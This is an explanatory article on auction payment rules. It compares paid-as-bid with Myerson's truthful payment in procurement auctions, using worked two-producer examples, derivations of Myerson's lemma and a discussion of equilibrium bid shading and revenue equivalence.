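# Paid-as-bid and Myerson payments in auctions: truthful bidding against ease of understanding

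## Allocation, payment and honest bidding

An auction uses participants' offers to decide who gets something and at what price. In the familiar kind, bidders compete to buy a seller's goods. In a procurement auction, bidders compete to do work for a buyer, so lower bids are better. Governments award construction contracts this way, and some blockchain networks (shared ledgers that many independent computers maintain) buy computing work similarly.

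Every auction needs an allocation rule, which turns the bids into shares of the work or goods, and a payment rule, which sets how much money changes hands. Both rules can use only the bids, because the auctioneer does not know what the work costs each bidder, and a bidder may profit from hiding this. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, analysed auctions as games between bidders with such private information. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, worked out which pairs of rules leave bidders no reason to lie.

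Under the Myerson payment rule, bidding honestly is the best choice whatever the other bidders do, but working out the payment can take calculus. The simplest alternative is the paid-as-bid rule, which multiplies a bidder's own bid by the share they get. This rule is easy to understand, but it rewards bids that differ from true costs.

### Cost, bid, share and profit

Take the buyer of work first. Each producer has a private cost *c*, the amount that one unit of work costs them. They submit a bid *b*, which amounts to a claim about *c* and may be false. The allocation rule gives them a share *x* of the work, the payment rule gives them a payment *p*, and doing the work costs them *c* times *x*. So

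profit = *p* − *c* × *x*

A producer whose cost for the whole job is 2 spends 0.50 on doing a quarter of it, so a payment of 0.70 leaves a profit of 0.20. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) uses this model for blockchain work. *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* (Archer and Tardos) had earlier modelled cost and profit in the same way for distributing jobs among computers of different speeds, where only a machine's owner knows its speed.

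In the model, a producer's cost is proportional to their share, so there is no fixed start-up cost and no saving on volume. Costs are also private in the strong sense that a producer who learned a rival's cost would have no reason to revise their own. Myerson separates two reasons why one bidder might not know another's valuation of a painting: they may not know how much the other enjoys looking at it, or the other may know something about whether it is a copy. In the second case, learning that a rival's valuation is low should change a bidder's own. The standard argument for honest bidding requires costs to be private as in the first case.

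Social cost is the sum of each producer's true cost multiplied by the share of the work the auction gives them. It excludes payments because they only move money from the buyer to the producers. It is lowest when the producer with the lowest true cost does all the work.

In procurement, an allocation rule is monotone if a producer who raises their bid, while the others keep theirs, never gets a larger share. Archer and Tardos proved that a payment rule can make honest bidding each producer's best strategy if and only if the allocation rule is monotone.

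The signs reverse when the auctioneer is selling goods rather than buying them. Each bidder has a private value *v* per unit and pays *p* instead of receiving it, so profit is *v* × *x* − *p*. A rule is monotone if a higher bid never brings a smaller share. Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the theory in this form. Shading means bidding away from the truth for profit, which a buyer does by bidding below true value and a producer by bidding above true cost.

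### What makes a bid the best one

The answer depends on how much a bidder has to know about the others.

A bid is a dominant strategy if it is a best choice whatever the others bid. A mechanism consists of an allocation rule and a payment rule, and it is truthful if bidding one's true cost or value is a dominant strategy for every bidder. (Economists also call such a mechanism "strategy-proof" or "dominant-strategy incentive-compatible".) The classic example is the second-price auction that Vickrey proposed. When a buyer uses it to procure work, the lowest bidder does all the work and receives the second-lowest bid. Suppose a producer's cost is 2 and the lowest rival bid is 3. Any bid below 3 wins the job at a price of 3, so lowering the bid or raising it slightly from 2 changes nothing, while a bid of 3.50 loses the job and the profit of 1. If the lowest rival bid is 1.50 instead, the producer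 can win only by bidding below 1.50, and would then be paid 1.50 for work that costs 2. A bid of 2 does at least as well as any other in both cases, so the producer does not need to know which case applies.

Many mechanisms offer no such bid. In a first-price auction the winner trades at their own bid, and the best bid depends on what the others do. Analysts then usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of bids from which no bidder can gain by changing only their own. Kesselheim (2020), in *Bayes-Nash Equilibria*, describes one for a first-price sale in which everyone bids their value except the bidder with the highest value, who bids the second-highest value and wins the tie. With values of 10, 7 and 4, the top bidder offers 7 and makes a profit of 3. A higher bid would reduce that profit and a lower one would lose the item, while the other two bidders could win only by paying more than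 the item is worth to them.

But that top bidder has to know about the 7. A bidder who has only beliefs about their rivals' costs or values must choose the bid that does best on average. Suppose a producer with a cost of 1 faces a single rival whose cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The lowest bidder wins the whole job and is paid their bid, and the rival bids their true cost. A bid just under 2 always wins and earns about 1. A bid just under 4 wins half the time and earns about 3 if it wins, or 1.50 on average, so the higher bid is better. The rival may be making a similar calculation. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every bidder has a plan that turns their own cost into a bid, and each plan is best on average given the others' plans and that bidder's beliefs about the others' costs.

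Sources use different standards for honest bidding. Myerson's original paper required only that honest reports be best on average, given bidders' beliefs. Archer and Tardos, like Brown University, set the stronger requirement that honesty be a dominant strategy. Garimidi and colleagues use dominance for their truthful mechanism and Nash equilibrium for their paid-as-bid one, where they assume that all producers know one another's costs. They defend this assumption by arguing that blockchain auctions are repeated and bids are public, so producers may learn from past bids. A producer bidding for the first time, or in a sealed auction, has no such record.

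### Two producers and one unit of work

A small example can carry both payment rules. Two producers compete for one unit of work that the buyer can divide between them. One has a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 2. The buyer does not want to hand everything to the cheaper one, perhaps for fear of depending on a single supplier, and so uses what Garimidi and colleagues call an alpha-proportional rule. It gives each producer a share proportional to their bid raised to the power minus alpha:

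share of producer *i* = *bᵢ*^(−α) ÷ (*b*₁^(−α) + *b*₂^(−α))

Alpha is a positive number that the buyer picks in advance. If alpha is 3 and both producers bid honestly, the bid of 1 gets a weight of 1/1³ = 1 and the bid of 2 gets a weight of 1/2³ = 1/8. The weights add up to 9/8, so the shares are 8/9 and 1/9.

The social cost is then 1 × 8/9 + 2 × 1/9 = 10/9, about 11% more than the cost of 1 if the cheaper producer did all the work. A smaller alpha splits the work more evenly and raises the social cost. At alpha = 1, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the social cost is 4/3. As alpha grows, the rule approaches winner-take-all.

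The rule is monotone. If the other producer still bids 1, the producer with a cost of 2 lowers their share from 1/9 to 1/28 by bidding 3, and raises it to 1/2 by bidding 1.

### Two ways to pay them

The paid-as-bid rule gives each producer their own bid per unit times their share:

*p* = *b* × *x*

If the producers bid their true costs of 1 and 2, the buyer pays them 8/9 and 2/9. These payments exactly cover their costs and leave no profit, so bidding honestly is a poor idea under paid-as-bid. When a single bidder wins everything, paid-as-bid is the first-price auction.

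The Myerson payment starts from the same product and adds something to it:

*p* = *b* × *x*(*b*) + ∫ *x*(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from *b* to infinity

Here *x*(*t*) is the share the producer would have got by bidding *t* while the others kept their bids. A producer receives their bid times their share, plus the area under *x*(*t*) for all bids above their own. For the producer with a cost of 1 in the example, *x*(*t*) is 1/(1 + *t*³/8), and the extra payment is the area under this curve to the right of *t* = 1. For a given allocation rule, no other payment makes honest bidding dominant once we fix what a bidder with a zero share receives, which is usually nothing.

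With a single winner, the curve is 1 up to the second-lowest bid and zero after it. The area is the gap between the two lowest bids, so the winner receives the second-lowest bid, as in Vickrey's auction. The formula is difficult only when the allocation rule splits the work along a smooth curve. Garimidi and colleagues expect that an auction program would then have to approximate the payment numerically.

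For the same bids, the Myerson payment is always at least as large as the paid-as-bid payment, because it is that payment plus an area. But truthful auctions do not necessarily cost the buyer more, because producers bid differently when they know they will be paid their own bid.

### Three meanings of "easy to understand"

Garimidi and colleagues recommend the paid-as-bid rule for its simplicity, meaning that users can see how their bid and their share determine their payment. A producer who bids 2 and gets a ninth of the work can multiply the two to confirm a payment of 2/9. To check a Myerson payment, the producer would need to know the other bids and calculate an area under a curve.

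Although payments are easier to trace back to bids under paid-as-bid, choosing a bid is easier under a truthful mechanism, because a producer needs to know only their own cost. Under paid-as-bid, they must guess their rivals' costs and how far those rivals will shade their bids. Vickrey counted "a considerable saving in mental strain" among the benefits of his auction, but bidders get that saving only if they can tell that honest bidding is in their interest, and they have some reason not to take the auctioneer's word for it. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, recalls that when Google began to sell advertising by auction, it wrongly told customers that its format was strategy-proof. Li thinks this was an honest mistake.

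Bidders may also want to check that the auctioneer applied the rule as announced. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) gives the example of a buyer who bids $100 in a second-price auction, wins, and gets a bill for $99. The buyer cannot tell whether somebody else bid $99 or the auctioneer made the figure up. In a first-price auction, the winner knows the bill should equal their own bid. This advantage is somewhat weaker when the work is divided between producers. A producer on the paid-as-bid rule can check that the payment equals their bid times their share, but the share of 1/9 depends on the rival's bid, which they may never see.

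A first-price auction makes the payment easy to understand and check, but makes it hard for the bidder to decide what to bid. Other auctions make bidding easy but rely on calculations that are hard to check. In a spectrum auction that Li dates to 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights. It made each station an offer and then lowered it step by step, and the station could stay in or quit. The calculations behind the offers had to account for up to 2.7 million possible interference conflicts between stations, and most bidders could not check them. But a station did not need to understand the calculations to see that it should stay in while the offer was above what the rights were worth to it and quit once the offer dropped below that.

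An experiment on a matching mechanism, not an auction, suggests that people can learn how a procedure produces its result without understanding that honesty is their best strategy. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 542 people on deferred acceptance, a procedure that assigns medical residents to hospitals and pupils to schools. Participants ranked four prizes, and ranking them honestly was a dominant strategy. The researchers taught one group to work out the result for themselves, and 76% of that group got the final training exercise right at the first attempt. On a later test of whether they understood that honest ranking was best, the same group averaged 56%, compared with 54% for people who had learned almost nothing about the procedure.

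A different group did much better, at 71%, without learning the calculation. The researchers told them only that the other participants' rankings determine which prizes a person can get, and that the person receives whichever of those they ranked highest. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) introduced this kind of description and points out that it allows a one-sentence explanation of why honesty is best: a person's own ranking cannot change which prizes are available to them, and an honest ranking gets them the best of those. Participants in the experiment did not have to understand a payment rule, so the gap may be a different size in auctions. Still, the result suggests that teaching bidders to compute a Myerson payment would be a poor way to convince them to bid their cost.

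## How the truthful payment is worked out

Whoever runs the auction must compute the Myerson payments, even if bidders never do. The derivation takes some algebra and one picture. It also proves Myerson's lemma, the result that essentially only one payment rule gives a buyer honest bids under a given allocation rule.

### Two producers who could imitate each other

Hold everyone else's bids fixed. One producer's share and payment then depend only on their own bid *b*, so write them as *x*(*b*) and *p*(*b*). The producer's cost might be *c* or some higher number *c*′, and the buyer cannot tell which. For honesty to be a dominant strategy, a producer with cost *c* must not gain by bidding *c*′, and a producer with cost *c*′ must not gain by bidding *c*:

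*p*(*c*) − *c* × *x*(*c*) ≥ *p*(*c*′) − *c* × *x*(*c*′)

*p*(*c*′) − *c*′ × *x*(*c*′) ≥ *p*(*c*) − *c*′ × *x*(*c*)

Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, start from the same pair of inequalities to work out what AI developers should pay the owners of training data. Rearranged, the two set limits on how much more the buyer pays for the lower bid:

*c* × [*x*(*c*) − *x*(*c*′)] ≤ *p*(*c*) − *p*(*c*′) ≤ *c*′ × [*x*(*c*) − *x*(*c*′)]

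The bracket is the extra work that comes with the lower bid. The extra payment must be at least what that work costs the lower-cost producer, who would otherwise bid *c*′, and at most what it would cost the higher-cost producer, who would otherwise bid *c*.

Since *c*′ is larger than *c*, the left side is at most the right side only if the bracket is zero or positive. So a higher bid can never bring a larger share. If it did, the higher-cost producer would need at least *c*′ per unit for the extra work, but anything above *c* per unit would tempt the lower-cost producer to bid *c*′ too, so no payment could keep both honest. *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited* (Apt and Heering, 2022) points out that this argument works for any share curve, smooth or not.

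In the running example, alpha is 3 and the two producers have costs of 1 and 2. Against a rival bid of 2, a bid of 1 wins a share of 8/9 and a bid of 2 wins 1/2, a difference of about 0.39. The buyer must therefore pay between 0.39 and 0.78 more for the bid of 1 than for the bid of 2. This range is wide, but it narrows as the two costs get closer together.

### From small steps to one payment

When a bid rises slightly, from *t* to *t* + *h*, the payment must fall by at least *t* times the drop in share and at most *t* + *h* times that drop. We can divide the range from the producer's bid *b* to some very high bid into steps of size *h*, then add up the lower limits and the upper limits separately. The two totals differ by *h* times the whole drop in share, which is at most *h* because nobody's share exceeds 1. As the steps get smaller, both totals approach the same number, so the allocation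 rule alone determines how much more the buyer pays for *b* than for the very high bid.

To find that number, draw the share curve with bids along the bottom and shares up the side. Cut the producer's share into thin horizontal strips. Each strip runs from the vertical axis to the curve, and its length is the bid at which the producer would lose that sliver of work. The steps above amount to paying for each sliver at exactly that bid. Stacked up, the strips fill a rectangle of width *b* and height *x*(*b*), plus everything under the curve to the right of *b*. If the payment falls to zero as the bid grows without limit, then

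*p*(*b*) = *b* × *x*(*b*) + ∫ *x*(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from *b* to infinity

Brown University's notes show the reverse case for sales, where a buyer's share rises with their bid. The buyer pays the area to the left of the curve that plots share against bid.

Textbooks often derive the formula from the slope of the curve, which can go wrong when the curve has jumps. Apt and Heering give the example of a bidder who gets nothing up to a bid of 1/2 and the whole item above it. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so multiplying each bid by the slope and integrating gives a price of zero, when the correct price is 1/2. Apt and Heering prove that the payment is unique, up to a constant, for every monotone rule. Adding up small steps also avoids the difficulty, because it never uses a slope.

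### The premium for honesty

The first term in the formula is the paid-as-bid payment. The second is a premium that depends on the bid in just the right way to make exaggeration pointless. A producer with cost *c* who bids *b* makes a profit of

(*b* − *c*) × *x*(*b*) + ∫ *x*(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from *b* to infinity

With an honest bid, the first part is zero and the premium is the whole profit. A producer who overstates their cost earns a markup of *b* − *c* on each unit but loses the part of the premium between *c* and *b*. The curve never rises, so it is at least as high as *x*(*b*) over that range, and the lost area is at least (*b* − *c*) × *x*(*b*), the total markup. Underbidding adds the area between *b* and *c* to the premium, but for the same reason that area is no larger than the loss the producer makes on the work.

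This argument holds whatever the rivals bid, so the payment makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy under every monotone allocation rule, as long as the area is finite.

Suppose the producer with a cost of 1 faces a rival bid of 2. Under paid-as-bid, raising their bid from 1 to 2 increases their profit from zero to 0.50. Under the Myerson payment, the same change earns them the same 0.50 markup but cuts their premium from 1.45 to 0.75, so their profit falls from 1.45 to 1.25. Bidding 0.50 would also lower their profit, because they would lose 0.49 on the work and gain only 0.47 in premium.

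### Why no simpler payment will do

The small steps determine how a producer's payment changes with its bid, but not the overall level of the payment. The buyer could add the same lump sum to the payment at every bid without changing what the producer should bid. Archer and Tardos allow this sum to depend on the other producers' bids, but not on the producer's own.

A further condition is needed to set the level of the payment. Garimidi and colleagues use the standard condition that the payment approaches zero as the bid grows without limit. If the buyer paid any less, producers with very high costs would lose money by bidding honestly, since their shares and premiums are close to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the Myerson payment is the smallest truthful payment that leaves no seller at a loss.

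Once the buyer has chosen an allocation rule, only one truthful payment meets this condition. Under the alpha-proportional rule with alpha above 1, the paid-as-bid payment also meets it, approaching zero because the share shrinks faster than the bid grows. But it differs from the Myerson payment, so it cannot be truthful, and neither can any other formula that meets the condition but gives different amounts. One popular alternative is the Shapley value, which pays each data owner the average improvement their data brings when added to every possible group of other owners' data. In a simulation of this payment by Fan and colleagues, a seller whose true cost is 5 does best by reporting 8.

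Only the amount of the truthful payment is unique, so the buyer can use any shortcut that gives the same amount. If producers care only about their average profit, the payment can also be random, and Archer and Tardos note that it then only has to match the formula on average. Apart from these two options, a buyer who wants a simpler truthful payment has to change how the auction divides the work.

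### When one producer takes the whole job

If the lowest bidder gets the whole job, the payment is the second-lowest bid, as in Vickrey's auction, because every part of the job has the same threshold. The producer with a cost of 1 wins the whole job at any bid below 2 and none of it above 2. An honest bid of 1 earns a premium of 1, and a bid of 1.50 would earn a premium of 0.50, so the bid and the premium add up to 2 either way.

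Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, call the threshold the critical bid, which they define for sales as the lowest bid that still wins. In any auction where each bidder either wins or loses outright, the truthful payment is the critical bid, so the auctioneer can find it without computing an integral.

The calculation is short when shares change at only a few bids, as the lecture notes for the University of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* show. Suppose a producer's share falls from 0.7 to 0.3 at a bid of 2, and to zero at a bid of 4. They lose 0.4 of the work at the first threshold and 0.3 at the second, so the payment is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2. Under the alpha-proportional rule, the share changes at every bid, so the sum becomes an integral.

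### The bill when the work is divided

With alpha at 3, the share curve is 1/(1 + *t*³/8) for the producer with a cost of 1 and 1/(1 + *t*³) for the producer with a cost of 2. If both bid honestly, their payments are:

| Producer | Bid × share (equal to true cost) | Premium (equal to profit) | Myerson payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1, share of 8/9 | 0.89 | 1.45 | 2.34 |
| Cost of 2, share of 1/9 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
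| Total | 1.11 | 1.57 | 2.68 |

The buyer pays about 2.4 times the social cost, and most of the difference goes to the cheaper producer. A second-price auction would have given that producer the whole job for 2. Dividing the work therefore costs the buyer an extra 0.68, of which 0.11 is extra production cost and 0.57 is extra profit for the two producers.

The total payment depends heavily on alpha. It is 2.03 at alpha = 10, where the cheaper producer does nearly all the work, and 3.88 at alpha = 2. At alpha = 1, the formula gives no finite payment, because the shares shrink so slowly that the area under each curve is infinite. Archer and Tardos prove that truthful payments can protect every honest producer from a loss only if this area is finite. A buyer who uses the alpha-proportional rule must therefore choose an alpha above 1 or cap the bids.

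A cap also limits how much one producer's high cost can raise the other's payment. If the more expensive producer's cost were 20 instead of 2, the cheaper producer's payment would rise from 2.34 to about 24.18, although their own cost would still be 1. A second-price auction has the same weakness and would pay 20. Garimidi and colleagues warn that the total payment has no upper limit, and suggest setting a maximum bid and dividing the work among only a fixed number of the lowest bidders.

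A producer who bids above the maximum gets no work, so the share curve drops to zero there and the integral stops. With a maximum of 4, the total payment in the running example falls from 2.68 to 2.41. Even alpha = 1 becomes workable, with a total payment of 3.23. A producer's share only falls as their bid rises, so their payment is at most the maximum bid times their share. Since the shares add up to 1, the total payment can never exceed the maximum bid. However, producers whose costs are above the maximum get no work, which may leave the buyer dependent on fewer suppliers.

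### Paying for bids that nobody made

The producer with a cost of 1 bids 1, does 8/9 of the work and receives 2.34. More than half of their premium comes from the shares of the work they would have had if they had bid above 2. They never made those bids and had no reason to consider them, so they can't explain the amount from their own experience of the auction.

The area is also awkward to calculate. At alpha = 3 it has an exact formula, but the formula contains logarithms and an arctangent. For most other values of alpha, the formula is longer or can't be written in elementary functions. A program can approximate the area by adding up narrow strips, but it has to stop at some bid, and stopping at 10 would leave out about 0.04 of the premium of 1.45.

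Myerson payments are easier to check under the alpha-proportional rule. A producer can use their own bid and share to calculate the combined weight of all the rival bids, which determines the whole curve. The Myerson payment is then the producer's bid times a number that depends only on alpha and their share. At alpha = 3, this multiplier is 2.34 for a share of 8/9, 0.87 for 1/2 and 0.17 for 1/9. A buyer could publish a table of multipliers, and producers could check their payments almost as easily as under paid-as-bid. They would still have to trust that these multipliers make truthful bidding most profitable. A cap would also complicate the table, because the multiplier would then depend on how far the bid is below the cap as well.

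Other auctions have no formula for the share curve. In *Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), several advertisers can win the same banner. An AI image generator combines their products in one picture, such as a hiker with one company's backpack and another's drink, and a higher bid gives an advertiser more influence over the picture. A second AI model scores how well the picture matches each advertiser's description, and this score is used as the advertiser's share. To find the score an advertiser would have got with a different bid, the auction has to generate more pictures.

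To test the Myerson price, the researchers held one advertiser's bid fixed and tried 21 bids for the other. They ran the auction five times at each bid, with five candidate pictures per run, so one advertiser's curve against one rival bid took 525 pictures. They then joined the points with straight lines to estimate the area under the curve. Scores did not rise perfectly smoothly with bids, so the resulting price was only approximately truthful. However, in two test scenarios, misreporting their value never raised an advertiser's profit by more than 4%.

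This is slow for an advertisement that has to appear while a page loads, so Sun and colleagues also tried a price that is faster to compute. They ran the auction once more without the advertiser, and charged the advertiser the amount by which their presence had reduced the picture's value to everyone else. This is the Clarke payment, used in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction. It is exactly truthful only if the auction always finds the best possible outcome, and an auction that picks the best of a few random pictures does not. In the same two scenarios, the possible gain from misreporting was mostly below 10%, but about ten times as large as under the Myerson price.

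The data market that Fan and colleagues study has a similar problem. A platform decides how much data to take from each seller by maximising the buyers' benefit minus the sellers' reported costs. Each point on a seller's curve requires solving this optimisation again with a different reported cost, so the integral requires solving it many times. The Clarke payment needs only one more optimisation per seller, with that seller left out, although this may still mean retraining a model. Fan and colleagues prove that the Clarke and Myerson payments are equal when the platform finds the best outcome and faces no constraints on how it combines the data.

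The same shortcut would not work for the alpha-proportional rule, which deliberately does not minimise social cost. Garimidi and colleagues show that it instead minimises the sum of each producer's bid multiplied by their share raised to the power 1 + 1/alpha, which penalises large shares. A Clarke payment based on that sum would give the producer with a cost of 1 about 1.89 instead of the truthful 2.34. Only one truthful payment approaches zero as the bid grows. The Clarke payment also approaches zero but is a different amount, so producers would again have a reason to misreport their costs.

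## Why bidders who are paid their bid do not bid their cost

Under paid-as-bid, a producer who bids *b* and gets a share *x*(*b*) makes a profit of

(*b* − *c*) × *x*(*b*)

A producer who bids their true cost makes no profit, however much work they get, because the payment only covers that cost. A higher bid makes a profit if it wins any work and zero if it doesn't, so it never does worse than an honest bid, whatever the rivals do. Under the alpha-proportional rule, every bid wins some share of the work, so any bid above cost earns strictly more profit than an honest one.

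Myerson's formula also implies that paid-as-bid cannot be truthful under any allocation rule that gives work to a producer who could have bid more and still won some. Paid-as-bid leaves out the premium, which is the area under the share curve above *b*, so the two payments are equal only where that area is zero. Since shares are never negative and never rise with the bid, the area is zero only if no higher bid would have won any work. Adding a lump sum would not make paid-as-bid truthful, because it does not change which bid is best.

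The one trivial exception is when a buyer knows a producer's exact cost and sets the maximum bid there. The producer can then do no better than bid its cost, but such a buyer would not need an auction.

Several European grid operators buy balancing power on a paid-as-bid basis. The operator looks for the cheapest combination of offers, but bidders inflate their offers, so that combination may not have the lowest true cost, as *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2018) points out.

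### How far above cost to bid

Suppose a producer raises their bid by a small amount. They earn that amount on all the work they keep, but they lose their markup, *b* − *c*, on the work that goes to rivals. At the best bid the gain and the loss balance, which happens when

*b* − *c* = *x*(*b*) ÷ (the rate at which the share falls as the bid rises)

A shop with no competitors sets its price the same way, except that it considers customers' demand instead of a share of the work. The markup is small if a producer's share falls steeply as its bid rises. If the buyer split the work equally regardless of the bids, raising a bid would not reduce the share, so there would be no limit to what a producer should ask.

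For the alpha-proportional rule, the condition that Garimidi and colleagues derive can be rearranged to

(*b* − *c*) ÷ *b* = 1 ÷ (α × (1 − *x*))

The left side is the part of the bid that is markup. It shrinks as alpha grows, because a larger alpha makes shares more sensitive to bids. It grows with the producer's own share, because a producer who already has most of the work faces little competition.

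In the running example, alpha is 3 and the producer with a cost of 1 faces a rival bid of 2. This producer's share is 1/(1 + *b*³/8), and the condition becomes 2*b*³ − 3*b*² − 8 = 0, which gives a best bid of about 2.27.

| Bid | Share | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.27 (best) | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
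| 3 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The producer's best bid is more than twice its cost, and higher than the bid of a rival whose cost is twice as high. Compared with bidding its cost, the producer is paid only slightly more, 0.92 instead of 0.89, but does less than half as much work. Nearly all the profit comes from this reduction in work, and the work it gives up goes to the higher-cost rival.

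Profit in the table also changes little near its maximum. Any bid between 2 and 2.60 earns at least 0.50, so a producer who knows what the rival will bid doesn't need to solve the equation exactly. Misjudging the rival lowers profit more. If the rival bids 4, the best reply is about 3.76 and earns 1.51, but a producer who expected a bid of 2 and offered 2.27 earns only 1.08. The opposite mistake, offering 3.76 against a bid of 2, cuts profit from 0.52 to 0.36. Either way, the producer loses about 30% of what they could have earned.

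A producer doesn't need to know every rival's bid to choose their own. Under the alpha-proportional rule, they need only the combined weight of the rival bids, which they can work out afterwards. When one bidder wins everything, they need only the probability distribution of the best rival bid, as *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) shows for first-price sales. A producer who bids often could estimate either of these from past rounds, but the estimate goes out of date when rivals change their bids, and rivals have reason to. The rival in the example makes no profit by bidding their cost of 2, so they would want to raise their bid, which would raise the first producer's best bid.

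A bidder's strategy can also go out of date when the buyer changes the rules. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (Feffer and Tokarski, 2026) describes a Chilean platform on which public hospitals buy medicines by auction. Each hospital chooses how much weight to give price, delivery terms and other features, so a supplier may bid in hundreds of auctions that could each call for a different strategy. Sometimes the same reasoning still works after a small change. For example, a bidder who knows how to shade in a first-price auction with one reserve price (the limit beyond which the auctioneer won't trade) can reason in the same way about another. But the paper shows that this isn't true of every change. When the buyer in a scoring auction changes the weight on price, suppliers can reason as before if the score depends only on their own price and quality, but not if it compares their price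 with the lowest competing one.

### One job and rivals whose costs nobody knows

Now suppose that the lowest bidder gets the whole job, and that producers know only how likely each possible cost is for their rivals. The share *x*(*b*) becomes the probability of winning with a bid of *b*. This probability is harder to work out because the rivals are shading their bids too.

*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) derives an exact solution to the simplest case for a sale, and the same steps work for procurement. In the procurement version, two producers have independent costs, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The derivation starts from the guess that both follow the same bidding plan, *β*(*c*), and that higher costs lead to higher bids.

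A producer with cost *c* could bid as if their cost were some other number *z*. They would then offer *β*(*z*) and win if the rival's cost is above *z*, which has a probability of 1 − *z*. Their average profit is

(*β*(*z*) − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

The plan is an equilibrium only if no pretence pays, so this profit must be highest at *z* = *c*. Setting its slope to zero there means that *β*(*c*) × (1 − *c*) must change at a rate of −*c*, and so must equal a constant minus *c*²/2. At *c* = 1 the product is zero, which makes the constant 1/2. Dividing by 1 − *c* gives

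*β*(*c*) = (1 + *c*)/2

A producer with a cost of 0.40 therefore bids 0.70. The rival's bids are spread evenly between 0.50 and 1, so a bid of *b* in that range wins with probability 2 − 2*b*. The average profit, (*b* − 0.40) × (2 − 2*b*), is highest at *b* = 0.70, where it is 0.18.

With *n* producers, the equilibrium bid is

*b* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*

so with ten producers the same cost leads to a bid of 0.46. This formula has a simple meaning. If a producer's cost is the lowest, then the other *n* − 1 costs all lie somewhere between *c* and 1, and the lowest of them is *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n* on average. Each producer bids what they expect the runner-up's cost to be, supposing that they themselves are the cheapest.

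### The same average bill

In a second-price auction, all bidders bid their own cost, so the winner is paid the runner-up's actual cost. In a first-price auction, the winner bids an estimate of the runner-up's cost and is paid that bid. The estimate is right on average, so the buyer pays the same amount on average in both auctions.

With two producers, the lower cost averages 1/3 and the higher cost averages 2/3. The winner of a first-price auction bids, and is paid, (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3 on average. The winner of a second-price auction is paid the higher cost, which also averages 2/3.

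Economists call this result revenue equivalence, and Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer trace it to Vickrey, Myerson, and Riley and Samuelson. The equality holds only on average. If the bidders' costs are 0.20 and 0.90, the buyer pays 0.60 in the first-price auction and 0.90 in the second-price auction. If they are 0.20 and 0.30, the buyer pays 0.60 and 0.30. The payment varies less in the first-price auction, with a standard deviation of 0.12 against 0.24, which may matter to a buyer with a fixed budget.

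This equality also follows from Myerson's lemma. In any equilibrium, the two inequalities behind the truthful payment must hold for average shares and average payments, so the average share at each cost determines the average payment at each cost, up to a constant. *Revenue Variance Minimization* (2024) points out that second-price, first-price and all-pay auctions (in which losers pay their bids too) can all produce the same allocation with different payment rules. If they do, and a producer with the highest possible cost earns nothing in any of them, the average bill is the same in all three.

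Bidders under paid-as-bid in effect add the Myerson premium to their own bids. In the two-producer example, a producer with cost *c* wins with probability 1 − *c*. The area under that line from 0.40 to 1 is 0.18, which is the average premium that a truthful auction would pay a producer with cost 0.40. Dividing this by the producer's 0.60 chance of winning gives 0.30, the same as the markup in its bid of 0.70 under paid-as-bid. A buyer therefore does not save the premium by switching to paid-as-bid.

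The result assumes that costs are private and independent, and that producers care only about average profit, know the distribution of costs and play the equilibrium. If producers dislike risk, they will bid lower in a first-price auction to improve their chances of winning, and the buyer will pay less than in a second-price auction. Links between jobs can also make bidders better off in one format than the other. Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer find that bidders prefer an open auction with a falling price when the jobs are substitutes and a first-price auction when they are complements.

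Producers' costs must also come from the same distribution, which is often unrealistic. *An Experimental Investigation of Procurement Auctions with Asymmetric Sellers* notes that a supplier's likely costs depend on its location, operations and scale. Unequal bidders shade their bids by different amounts, so a first-price auction can pick the wrong winner. Roughgarden and colleagues give Vickrey's example of a sale in which one buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the other's anywhere from 0 to 2. In equilibrium, the weaker buyer bids 0.67 when they value the item at 1, while the stronger buyer bids only 0.57 when they value it at 1.50, and loses. Still, *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (2022) proves that a first-price equilibrium always achieves at least about 86% of the best possible total value. When the two formats choose different winners, their average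 bills can differ, and either can be cheaper.

Bids also depend on what bidders know about each other. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris therefore calculate lower and upper bounds on the revenue from a first-price auction that hold for a given distribution of values, whatever the bidders know about each other.

Revenue equivalence applies to auctions that divide the work in the same way, so it does not carry over directly to the alpha-proportional rule, where switching to paid-as-bid changes the division. In the best-reply condition, the producer with the larger share adds the larger percentage markup, which moves work towards the more expensive producer. The average bill could therefore rise or fall.

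### Letting the auction do the shading

If everyone can predict how bidders will shade their bids, the auction could shade the bids for them. Suppose two producers have costs between 0 and 1. Each reports a cost to the auction, which converts it into an equilibrium bid and runs an ordinary first-price auction. If a producer reports 0.40, the auction bids 0.70 for them and pays them 0.70 if they win. A producer whose cost is 0.40 can't gain by reporting a different cost, because that would only change the bid and 0.70 is already their best bid in equilibrium. Reporting costs truthfully is therefore an equilibrium.

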